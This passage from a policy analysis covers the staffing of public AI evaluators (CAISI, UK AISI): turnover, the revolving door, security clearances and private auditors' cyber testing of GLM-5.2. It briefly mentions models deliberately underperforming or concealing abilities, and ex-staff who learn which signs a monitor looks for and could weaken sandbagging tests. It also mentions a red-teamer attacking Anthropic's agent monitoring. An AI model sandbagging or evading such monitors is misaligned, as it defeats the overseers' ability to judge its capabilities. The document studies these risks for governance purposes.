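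The Tech Force's corporate partners include OpenAI, Meta and Google's public-sector business, according to OPM. About 30 companies supply managers, who take leave from their jobs and don't have to sell their shares. Fortune (2026) reports that after two years, members can apply for full-time jobs at the partner companies, which have promised to consider them. MeriTalk describes the work as modernising the government's technology, and the agencies that OPM's director has named as hosts don't test frontier models. The Tech Force is therefore an unlikely source of evaluators for CAISI, but it shows how an administration might borrow them from developers.

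### Three meanings of permanence

A public body can have permanent posts, long-serving staff or institutional memory without having the other two. Someone in a permanent post can resign next month, and someone on two-year terms can keep renewing them for a decade. The body can retain what its staff learned about a developer after they have all left, provided that they kept the records and the test code and trained their successors.

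A permanent post protects an official's independence, because someone ministers can't easily dismiss is freer to report unwelcome results. Staff who stay also learn which of a developer's claims have proved reliable and whom to ask at the company when a log looks odd. Institutional memory lets the organisation run the same test on this year's model and last year's, and check a new safety report against the promises in the old one.

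The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hires its most senior engineers on temporary terms. Most of its early leaders have left, and how long the engineers stay doesn't seem to be public. The institute is strongest at retaining knowledge when staff leave. It says it has long-term funding commitments as well as its annual budget. It has also built and publicly released Inspect, a set of software tools for running evaluations, so when an evaluator leaves, the next one can run the same test with the same code.

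CAISI is much less permanent in practice. A federal job with no end date gives little protection in the first year, as the threatened cuts at NIST showed, and a director has even less, as Collin Burns found. It helps that CAISI is part of NIST, which has kept the country's measurement standards for more than a century and knows how to preserve a method after its inventor retires. CAISI's test software would also survive a change of staff. But if the centre stops publishing its results, the only record of them will be in its own files.

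### What short stays cost

A unit of *N* people who stay for *T* years on average has to hire *N*/*T* people a year to keep its size. If a recruit needs *m* months to learn the job, the share of staff who have finished learning is 1 − *m*/(12*T*). The table applies these formulas to a unit of 100 people. The last column assumes that everyone stays for exactly the average time.

| Average stay | Hires a year | Productive share if learning takes 6 months | Productive share if it takes 12 months | Staff who were there three years ago |
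|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 years | 33 | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 years | 20 | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 years | 10 | 95% | 90% | 70% |

Raising the average stay from two years to five, with six months of learning, gives the unit 15 more productive people and saves 30 hires a year. The formula understates the gain because it leaves out the time colleagues spend teaching recruits. If each recruit takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time while learning, the unit loses the work of five more people when staff stay two years and two more when they stay five. That leaves the equivalent of 70 productive people with two-year stays and 88 with five-year stays.

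UK AISI may find it harder to hire new staff than to train them. It has been growing by about 36 people a year. If its 100 technical staff each stayed for only two years, it would have to hire 50 people a year just to stay the same size. Short terms would also use up the supply of candidates faster. If only 300 qualified people in the world would accept public-sector pay, and each served one two-year term, a unit of 100 would have employed all of them after six years. With five-year terms this would take fifteen years, and by then universities would have trained many more.

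A supervisor can shorten the time recruits need to learn the job. A recruit who has already used Inspect at a university or a private auditor becomes useful at UK AISI sooner, which is one benefit of giving the software away. Someone who has tested models at a developer may need only weeks to learn the tests, but would need longer to learn what the institute knows about other companies.

Banking regulators have had trouble keeping staff for decades. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. Of those who started in 1988, 88 per cent stayed in regulation for three years or more, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. People with more education left sooner, mainly because more of them moved to private firms. The CVs came from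 a professional networking website, so they may overrepresent people who change jobs, but that bias alone seems unlikely to explain such a large fall.

### The savings banks that lost their supervisors

The formula treats an experienced supervisor as one more productive worker. A supervisory office's move from Arkansas to Texas gives some idea of what happens to the supervised firms when such people leave. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and traditionally lent the money for home mortgages. Twelve regional banks supervised them. In 1983 the regional bank for five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months of getting approval. Its staff received poor relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including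 its chief. Only two of those who remained worked in the field, and they shared almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. In the later years of the thrift crisis, supervisors normally had no more than three thrifts each.

The move had nothing to do with the thrifts' health, and the federally chartered ones followed the same rules as those elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare how much the two groups changed between the end of 1981 and the middle of 1985. They measured the share of a thrift's assets in risky property investments that Congress had only recently allowed. This share followed parallel trends in the two groups before the move. Afterwards, it rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more at the thrifts that had lost their supervisors, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Those thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. They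 reported stronger capital than other thrifts only because they used accounting devices, while their core capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to the others.

The Texas oil boom probably doesn't explain the result, because Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they left out Texas and when they compared Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the same five states had a different supervisor and showed no such change. The paper estimates that the extra risk raised the thrifts' odds of failure by 30 per cent and led to about 24 additional failures, costing the public insurance fund $5.4 billion. The version published in 2021, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, reaches the same main conclusions.

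This is good evidence that losing supervisors matters even when the rules stay the same. It is weaker evidence for the value of experience, because the region lost people and experience at the same time. The end of the episode suggests that general skill counted for more than familiarity with particular firms. In early 1986 the other regional banks lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. These staff knew the thrifts only from the files, yet the extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, and they sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Kandrac and Schlusche think that supervisors who knew the firms might have achieved more.

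*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, examines a milder loss, the closure of a bank supervisor's local offices. The banks those offices had covered lent more and took more risk, and more of them failed in the crisis of 2008–09. The paper attributes this to distance, because nearby supervisors made banks recognise losses sooner and limited large payouts to shareholders. An evaluator who sees a frontier model only for a week before release might be at a similar distance from its developer.

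The supervisors in both studies could give orders or call on someone who could. Only the AI Office can do the same. If UK AISI lost three-quarters of its evaluators, developers would lose a source of useful test results but wouldn't escape any legal constraint, so their behaviour might change less than the thrifts' did.

### Staying too long

An evaluator who joined UK AISI in 2023 learned to test chatbots that answered questions. By 2026 the job was largely to test agents that work through long tasks with software tools, and anyone who stopped learning in between would be of little use now. In the table above, the 40 per cent of staff who remember a developer's models from three years ago are also the most likely to have learned methods that no longer work. Collins and Evans similarly suggest that expertise decays without practice.

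Long service can also suggest that nobody else wants to hire the person. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated staff left banking regulation sooner, so the people who remained for decades probably included fewer of the best. A supervisor that measured its success only by staff retention could end up with a stable team that developers could easily outwit.

Supervisors can keep their staff's skills current by having them do technical work. UK AISI's researchers publish and run their own experiments, which should keep them closer to the field than officials who only read reports. A supervisor can also lend staff to a university for a year or rehire people who left. An evaluator who returns after three years at a developer brings knowledge that the institute could not have taught. The institute loses that person for three years, and their replacement has to learn the job, but it may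 still benefit overall.

### Borrowing staff from developers

Secondments from developers would solve much of the pay problem. An engineer who could spend two years at CAISI, keep receiving shares and return to the old job would give up only the difference in salary. The supervisor would get someone who knows how frontier models are trained today.

American law used to make it hard for the government to hire technologists who keep ties to their employers. Federal employees may not take outside pay for government work, and a company that kept releasing shares to an employee on leave might appear to be providing such pay. In March 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that cleared the way for these hires, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). OPM plans to use the opinion to create other programmes.

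A recruit on CAISI's top salary who kept receiving Anthropic shares at the company's average rate, about $830,000 a year, would get about four-fifths of their income from a company that CAISI tests.

A separate criminal law covers this conflict. Unless the agency grants a waiver, federal employees can't work on a matter that would directly affect a company's finances if they own more than a small amount of its stock, still work there, or have arranged to work there later. All three apply to someone on leave from OpenAI, who therefore couldn't test OpenAI's models. It is less clear whether the law would stop them from testing Anthropic's, since a bad result for Anthropic might help OpenAI. But Anthropic gives CAISI access voluntarily and would surely refuse to show an unreleased model to a rival's employee. The borrowed engineer would be left with general work, such as building tools, and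 would do little of the testing that needs their scarce skills.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told reporters that the government could deal with these problems, though "the ethics lawyers hate me" for saying so. He may be right about the Tech Force, whose members mostly modernise government systems. A supervisor of frontier developers is a harder case, because the handful of companies it would supervise are also the only ones that could lend it staff.

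Hiring people who have resigned from a developer and sold their shares avoids most conflicts of interest. US federal ethics rules still normally bar new employees from specific cases involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides that the government's need outweighs the concern. A supervisor that hires from developers on two-year terms must therefore either grant many exceptions or go without its recruits' most useful knowledge for half their stay. A term of four years or more reduces that period to a quarter of the stay or less.

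Borrowed staff can also take what they learn back to their employers. A developer's employee who spent two years at UK AISI would learn how the institute tries to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Back at the company, that person could make the test less useful without leaking anything, just by knowing which signs the institute looks for. Loans from universities carry much less of this risk, as do loans between supervisors, such as those that brought in thrift supervisors in 1986.

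### Does the prospect of a private job make supervisors lenient?

Most evaluators who leave government will go to private employers, whether or not they were on secondment from a developer. Economists call movement between regulators and regulated firms the revolving door. One theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them, and another is that they are tougher, because firms will pay more for someone who has shown skill and learned complicated rules. The evidence, mostly from American finance, supports both.

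The best evidence that officials who later work for the other side are tougher enforcers comes from the SEC. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 58 per cent were still at the SEC and 31 per cent had left for private law firms. The lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been harsher while at the SEC. Specialisation at the 75th percentile, rather than the median, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and a 7.4 per cent greater likelihood of naming the chief executive as a defendant.

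The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, so it can't show whether lawyers quietly dropped investigations. The results were also weaker in some tests, including those for lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Abler lawyers may both win more money and get better job offers, although the paper tries to allow for this.

Lucca and colleagues found a similar pattern in banking. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if regulators earned private jobs by being lenient. But the study compares whole states and years, not individual decisions. In their summary for the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), they warn against treating the result as conclusive.

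The best evidence of leniency comes from patents, because researchers can match examiners' individual decisions to their later jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, used more than a million applications to the US patent office, which assigns them to examiners more or less at random. Examiners who later joined a private firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents than expected. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district, which might have hired them too. Other inventors cited patents granted to a future employer 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that those patents were worse. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

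Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied the records of 22 million US federal employees. Some restrictions on later jobs apply only above a certain salary, and in 33 agencies staff clustered just below it. On average, 49 per cent of the people in those agencies responded to the threshold, giving up $6,400 a year to stay under it. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the clustering there began in 2014. Once the restrictions applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside prospects had worsened, brought more enforcement actions, whereas the toughness theory predicts fewer.

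These results conflict less than they seem to. An SEC lawyer's success in court is public, and defence firms want to hire lawyers who win. But a patent examiner's leniency is very hard to notice, because supervisors rarely check the decisions properly. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) also concludes from the wider literature that the effect depends on the agency.

An evaluator's job has both kinds of task. Finding a serious flaw in a frontier model is visible and impressive, and a developer would pay well for someone who can do it. When an evaluator finds no flaw, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the evaluator made too little effort. An evaluator who wanted a job at a developer could stop fine-tuning a little early, report that the model lacked the ability, and still look honest. Leniency is therefore most likely in the tests for hidden ability, which also need the most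 technical depth.

Checking officials' work is probably the most effective safeguard against leniency. Using a model of the federal workforce, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the ban on contact with a former agency from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent. Doubling the chance of catching a lenient official would halve it, though 4.1 per cent fewer people would want to work in government. A supervisor of AI developers could have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of tests without telling the first. The simulated percentages are rough guides, but such checks would cost little compared with an evaluation.

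Supervisors who come from industry may also be lenient even if they want nothing from it. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and turned to a different risk of capture, which they call unexplored. The worry in the later overview on the CLS blog is that the SEC's division heads share the industry's outlook. Former staff of AI developers might likewise accept a test as adequate because everyone they used to work with did. deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers from private firms were neither softer nor harsher than others in the smaller set of cases where they could check, but those cases had a law and a judge to set the standard. Frontier evaluation has no settled standard, so shared assumptions could do more damage there.

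### Rules on leaving for a developer

An American evaluator can leave CAISI and start work at OpenAI immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains that most federal restrictions limit only what former officials may say to the government on a new employer's behalf. They can never represent the company to the government on a specific matter they worked on personally, such as CAISI's evaluation of a particular model. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on official matters for a year. They may still advise colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO, a watchdog group, pointed out when a former head of SEC enforcement joined a law firm.

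The one-year ban doesn't reach CAISI's scientists. It applies from a salary of about $195,230, which is 86.5 per cent of a 2025 pay level for political appointees ($225,700). The top of CAISI's advertised range that December was $195,200, and location pay doesn't count towards the threshold. If Congress let CAISI pay $400,000, as the FDA can, its best evaluators would fall under the ban. Few engineers would mind, because a developer hires them to work on models and can send somebody else to talk to CAISI.

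In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require senior civil servants to get approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. More junior staff need approval in certain cases, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or seen its competitors' confidential information. Most UK AISI evaluators would meet both conditions. The government can impose a waiting period, or forbid the person to lobby it or use privileged information. But the rules aren't statutory, so the government has little power over someone who ignores them after leaving.

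American banking has a stricter rule. A senior examiner who has been responsible for a bank can't take a paid job there for a year, but can work for any other bank. Applied to AI, the rule would let an evaluator who had tested only Google's models join OpenAI, but one who had tested every leading developer's models would have to wait a year before joining any of them. The developer's pay lost in that year would be more than most recruits earn at UK AISI in five years. A government that wanted such a rule would have to pay people while they waited, or assign each evaluator to one or two companies and give up some of the comparisons between developers that make a public evaluator useful.

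## What security clearances give public staff, and what they cost

Premise 5 also covers security clearances, which let officials compare what a model reveals with classified information. But private firms' staff can hold clearances too, and clearance rules exclude many of the people a supervisor most wants to hire.

### Levels and waiting times

Every British civil servant goes through a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record, but this isn't a security clearance. The table gives the three clearance levels that matter most for AI work. The information on access and checks comes from the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, and the residence periods come from the AI Security Institute's careers page.

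| Level | What it opens | Main extra checks | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material useful to terrorists; some sensitive sites | Security Service records | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Also credit and financial history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Also a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 10 years or more |

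The United States grants security clearances at the Confidential, Secret and Top Secret levels. The most sensitive intelligence is kept in separate compartments, and an official needs further approval for access to each one.

Britain's vetting service aims to finish 85 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that it finished only 7 per cent of DV cases on time in April 2022. Jarvis, the minister responsible, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) that the service was meeting all its targets again. The government doesn't publish detailed waiting times, so outsiders can't check how long the slowest cases take.

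American waits are longer. Contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. More than half of each wait comes after the investigation, while officials decide on the completed file. Government-wide figures, which include federal employees, are lower. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives 205 days for Top Secret and either 92 or 104 for Secret, because two official reports differ for the same quarter. Congress's auditor, the GAO, has found errors and gaps in the statistics. The British figures are targets for the fastest 85 per cent of cases, while the contractor figures are averages of all cases, so the difference in waits between the two countries is probably smaller than it looks.

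About 80 per cent of the people the US government vets can start work on a preliminary decision, before their vetting is complete, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though only about half of agencies supplied data. An evaluator in this position could run unclassified tests but would have to leave the classified work to others.

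### A clearance doesn't open every file

A cleared person can see a particular file only if they also need it for their work, a condition officials call "need to know". American statistics therefore count eligible people who have access separately from those who do not. An evaluator at UK AISI with DV clearance could not read GCHQ's files on a foreign hacking group out of curiosity, and GCHQ would decide whether testing a model was a good enough reason.

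Clearances also give supervisors no right to see a developer's secrets, such as a model's weights or training records. Those belong to the company, and a supervisor needs the company's agreement or a statute to see them. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, hold the highest clearances in the country, yet in August 2026 the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was still asking developers for their models. "We want access to all the models", he said, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Parts of the agency had by then temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls.

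*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June, provides for a voluntary arrangement in which a developer gives the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, on terms that protect the company's confidential information. The order also rules out using the arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through UK AISI, a civilian body. Clearances may still help a supervisor persuade a developer to share an unreleased model, since sharing is less risky when the state has vetted the recipients and they work on secure computers.

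### Which tasks need classified knowledge

If a model explains how to make a toxic chemical, a supervisor deciding how much this matters has to know whether the explanation is correct, whether anyone could find it in a library, and whether the people likely to misuse it already know it. A good chemist can usually answer the first two questions from published work, but answering the third may require intelligence reports. Explanations of nuclear weapons are harder to check because governments keep much of the correct physics and engineering secret, so published work may not show whether the model is right.

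| Supervisory task | Does it need classified knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Measuring whether a model can find and exploit software flaws | No |
| Judging whether its attacks exceed what hostile states can already do | Yes |
| Checking its advice on designing a nuclear weapon | Usually |
| Checking its advice on chemical or biological weapons | Partly, since much of the science is public |
| Finding out whether a model is hiding an ability | No, though the ability itself may be secret |
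| Testing whether an agent does harmful things nobody asked for | No |
| Reviewing a developer's risk governance and records | No |

Roughly a quarter of the work of testing a model clearly needs secret knowledge, judging by estimates from experts whom Stein and colleagues surveyed. Of the four demanding kinds of test the experts listed, only one clearly does, in which weapons experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It takes 10 to 100 of the 43 to 420 person-months that the experts' figures imply for one model. The true share depends on how far the other tests also cover weapons and cyberattacks.

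Uncleared evaluators can do much of the work even in that quarter. They can build the test, run it and pass the answers to cleared specialists for grading. But the specialists may be unable to explain a grade, and then the evaluators can't tell whether to change the question or how they prompt the model. In Collins and Evans's terms, somebody has to be able to discuss both AI evaluation and the specialists' field, and that person needs a clearance too. A supervisor could manage with a few such people.

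Private firms already build tests in sensitive fields. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models were right about half the time, and the best model about two-thirds of the time. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. The results are useful evidence of models' knowledge and caution, but no one can tell from a score of two-thirds whether any answer would have given a weapons programme new information.

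### Joint testing with security agencies

CAISI has combined the two kinds of knowledge by bringing other agencies into its tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so that evaluators could see what a model could do when it didn't refuse. Staff from elsewhere in government may take part, and the task force that CAISI leads regularly comments on the work. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments.

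The executive order moved the most sensitive judgement away from CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency now run a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold, and the director of NIST is only consulted on how to build the process. The NSA knows more than CAISI about what foreign hackers can do, but it probably has less experience of telling whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a badly designed test.

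### What secrecy does to a test

A secret test is harder to correct. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA labels a model using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate" but doesn't guarantee them a copy.

This matters for safety as well as fairness. In the faulty set-up described earlier, a program cuts off text the model needs. A developer that saw the logs might notice the fault at once, because it knows how its model normally behaves. If the logs stay secret, the fault will remain, and the NSA could clear a model that would be very useful to an attacker with a better program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related complaint that the NSA's director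 both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

Governments have good reasons to hide test questions. Published attack techniques might help attackers, and developers' models might learn the answers in training. But any private auditor can withhold test data without classifying it, as Scale does with DualChem's data to stop models from learning it.

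Secrecy can spread to work that was public. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order that CAISI stop publishing its findings. His letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) argues that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped American businesses choose safer ones. He asked the officials to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to allow publication where possible.

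### Private firms can hold clearances

Private contractors' employees also hold security clearances. According to ClearanceJobs, about 984,000 of them are enrolled in the American system that continuously checks cleared staff, making up about a quarter of the people in it.

Neither a person nor a company can simply apply for a security clearance. In Britain, an employer or a government body has to sponsor the individual and confirm that the job needs a clearance. According to the guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the sponsor also owns the clearance. An evaluator who leaves UK AISI for a private auditor therefore can't take the clearance along and needs a sponsor for the new job.

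A company that wants to keep classified material on its own premises needs a facility clearance. In both countries, a government body usually has to sponsor the company because a contract requires the clearance. Officials then look at who owns the company, vet its senior managers and inspect its security. Foreign ownership can slow or stop the process. Small firms may not have to build secure premises. NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the US government on industrial security, heard that small contractors and universities can do secret and top-secret work on another provider's systems.

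Whether METR or the other specialist AI auditors hold clearances doesn't seem to be public, but some non-government organisations with AI expertise do cleared work. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity, has an Offensive Security Unit that designs and evaluates AI-assisted cyberattacks with government partners, and it recruits people who can pass DV. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models under the executive order. These centres already have secure buildings, and their Defense Department contracts limit their outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The proposal would add time and cost, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

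All these arrangements depend on the government. An auditor that a developer hires has no government contract for that work, so nobody in government has a reason to sponsor its staff or show them intelligence. If the government hires the same auditor, the auditor's staff can see secrets, but they are then working for the public supervisor. The government's advantage over private auditors is that it controls who learns its secrets and why. It doesn't need to employ the evaluators itself to have that advantage.

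### Who can't get a clearance in time

The British residence rule fits UK AISI's hiring badly. SC usually requires at least two years' residence, so a researcher who moves from San Francisco to London for a 24-month appointment would normally meet the requirement only as the appointment ended. DV would take ten years. A British citizen returning from a decade in California could have the same difficulty, because the rule concerns residence.

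The institute avoids much of this because, according to its careers page, only some posts need vetting. Even so, its 2025 advertisement for someone to lead research on where AI is heading required SC and a willingness to undergo DV, although the job wasn't to test models for weapons knowledge. The public can't see how many of the institute's evaluators are cleared. If it has recently recruited many of its best people from abroad, its most technically skilled staff and those with access to secrets may largely be different people.

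CAISI excludes people before the clearance stage because it requires all employees to be US citizens, including those who write voluntary standards, according to its careers page. CAISI probably couldn't relax this rule by itself, since most federal jobs are limited to citizens.

How many candidates CAISI's citizenship rule excludes depends on how many qualified people are US citizens. Studies of AI researchers tend to record where they studied or worked, not their citizenship, so the share can only be a guess. Suppose, as before, that 300 people in the world could do an evaluator's work and would accept public pay. The rule leaves 150 of them if half are US citizens and 75 if a quarter are. CAISI's budget could pay for 40 to 60 people at most, so with a pool of 75 it would have to hire more than half of them. At CAISI's present size, the rule makes hiring difficult but not impossible. If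 CAISI were as large as UK AISI and a quarter of the 300 were citizens, it would run out of eligible people.

Delay does less harm than exclusion, but it matters more when appointments are short. A recruit who waits 243 days for a Top Secret clearance has used a third of a two-year term before starting classified work, although learning the job can fill some of that time. Candidates may also give up before the clearance arrives. Under the British guidance, applicants should keep their current job until the sponsor confirms the clearance, and even the target for DV is 95 days, in a field where people expect to be hired within a week. Departments can ask for faster handling of up to 3 per cent of their requests, according to the National Audit Office, which would help with a few senior recruits. The executive order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, which is too short to clear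 a team, so the specialists have to be in place already.

In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a two-year post in the Offensive Security Unit, paying £45,505 to £51,465. Eligibility for Developed Vetting (DV) was essential. The institute also wanted practical experience of attacking computer systems, while deep machine-learning expertise was "welcome but not required". Applicants had to state their nationality at birth, any other nationality and their town of birth, and confirm that they had lived in Britain for the past ten years or explain where they had been. The institute warned that past nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth could all restrict eligibility.

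That may be the right choice for a unit that needs hackers more than AI researchers, and one advertisement can't show who applied. But a hacker who already had the machine-learning skills could have applied for a level 4 job at UK AISI, which paid at least £85,000 and may not have required DV.

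## Private auditors and public evaluators compared on technical depth

METR, a leading private auditor, listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, compared with about 100 at UK AISI. This makes premise 4 doubtful if it means that private auditors can hire more evaluators than governments can. But the sceptic may care more about skill than numbers, and think that METR's staff know more than UK AISI's. The best way to find out is to compare what private and public evaluators produce when they examine the same models.

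### The main private auditors

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents. According to its own profile, it is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, although developers give it a lot of free access to their models. Its donors include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the EU AI Office assess loss-of-control risk. Two of the three public bodies therefore help fund the private auditor that a sceptic would be most likely to propose as their replacement.

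In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed part of Anthropic's report on its own risks, according to METR's list of publications. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* name most of the other private auditors active in late 2026. The documents call some of these auditors "embedded", meaning that the auditor's staff work inside the company for a time.

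| Auditor | Specialism | Recent work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Agents and loss of control | Six staff inside Anthropic; two assessments planned at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Models that secretly work against their developers | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | How agents behave | Six weeks at OpenAI, reviewing its tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Models' internals | Monitoring training runs at OpenAI |
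| SecureBio | Biological risks | Limited reviews for Anthropic |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | General consulting | Embedded evaluator at Anthropic |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | An assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |

Accenture is much larger than the others and has the closest commercial ties to a developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

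### One model, three evaluators

Evaluators are usually hard to compare because developers give them different access. GLM-5.2 avoids this problem because the Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights in June 2026, so evaluators could test it without the developer's permission. Two public bodies and a private company then tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The public bodies' findings are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the company's are in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026).

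| | CAISI | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser; 285 hacking puzzles | 70 short tasks; simulated company networks | Short tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real targets |
| Effort | Up to 300 messages on each browser flaw | 5 attempts at each short task; 10 runs on one large network | Not published |
| Closest earlier models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks; Opus 4.5 on networks | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
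| Stated limits | Did not remove the model's own refusals | Little tuning to get the best from the model; few networks; no active defenders | None |

All three put GLM-5.2 at about the level of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI and Irregular also both found that the model started long attacks well but failed to finish them. On UK AISI's largest published network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On Irregular's multi-stage attacks, it often completed an early stage but never a whole attack.

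If private auditors had much more technical depth than public evaluators, Irregular would probably have found something that CAISI and UK AISI missed, but it didn't. Irregular's agreement with the two public bodies is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other, because Irregular used its own test suites. CAISI ran its agent tests with Inspect, UK AISI's software, so a fault in Inspect could affect both sets of results.

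The public evaluators also published far more of their method. CAISI, for example, gives margins of error. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points on the browser flaws, plus or minus 0.9, against 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Irregular doesn't give a margin of error, the number of attempts or the computing budget. This doesn't show that its staff know less, since a company may keep such details for its clients. But an official deciding whether to trust the results could check CAISI's work and not Irregular's.

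CAISI also guarded against mistakes that make a model look weaker than it is. It first checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. Those tests need no tools, so this check would miss a fault in the program that connects the model to a command line, such as the truncated output in the earlier example. For the browser-flaw test, CAISI partly covered that gap by tuning its agent program to closely match the test's official version.

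UK AISI made five attempts per task to compare models' average success over 70 tasks, which means 350 attempts per model. A rare success on a single task hardly matters for that comparison, so five attempts were not a mistake here, as they were in that same example, where the official learned very little from five failures.

None of the three tests required evaluators to find an ability that a model conceals, which is the hardest skill. CAISI did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and UK AISI says that its limited tuning probably led it to underestimate the model slightly. The comparison therefore shows that public evaluators can match a specialist company on ordinary cyber evaluation, but not whether they can match one on the work for which premise 1 is most plausible.

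### Checking a developer's claims

CAISI checked DeepSeek's claims about another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI concluded in May 2026 that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before it saw any results, and two of the tests were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on those two.

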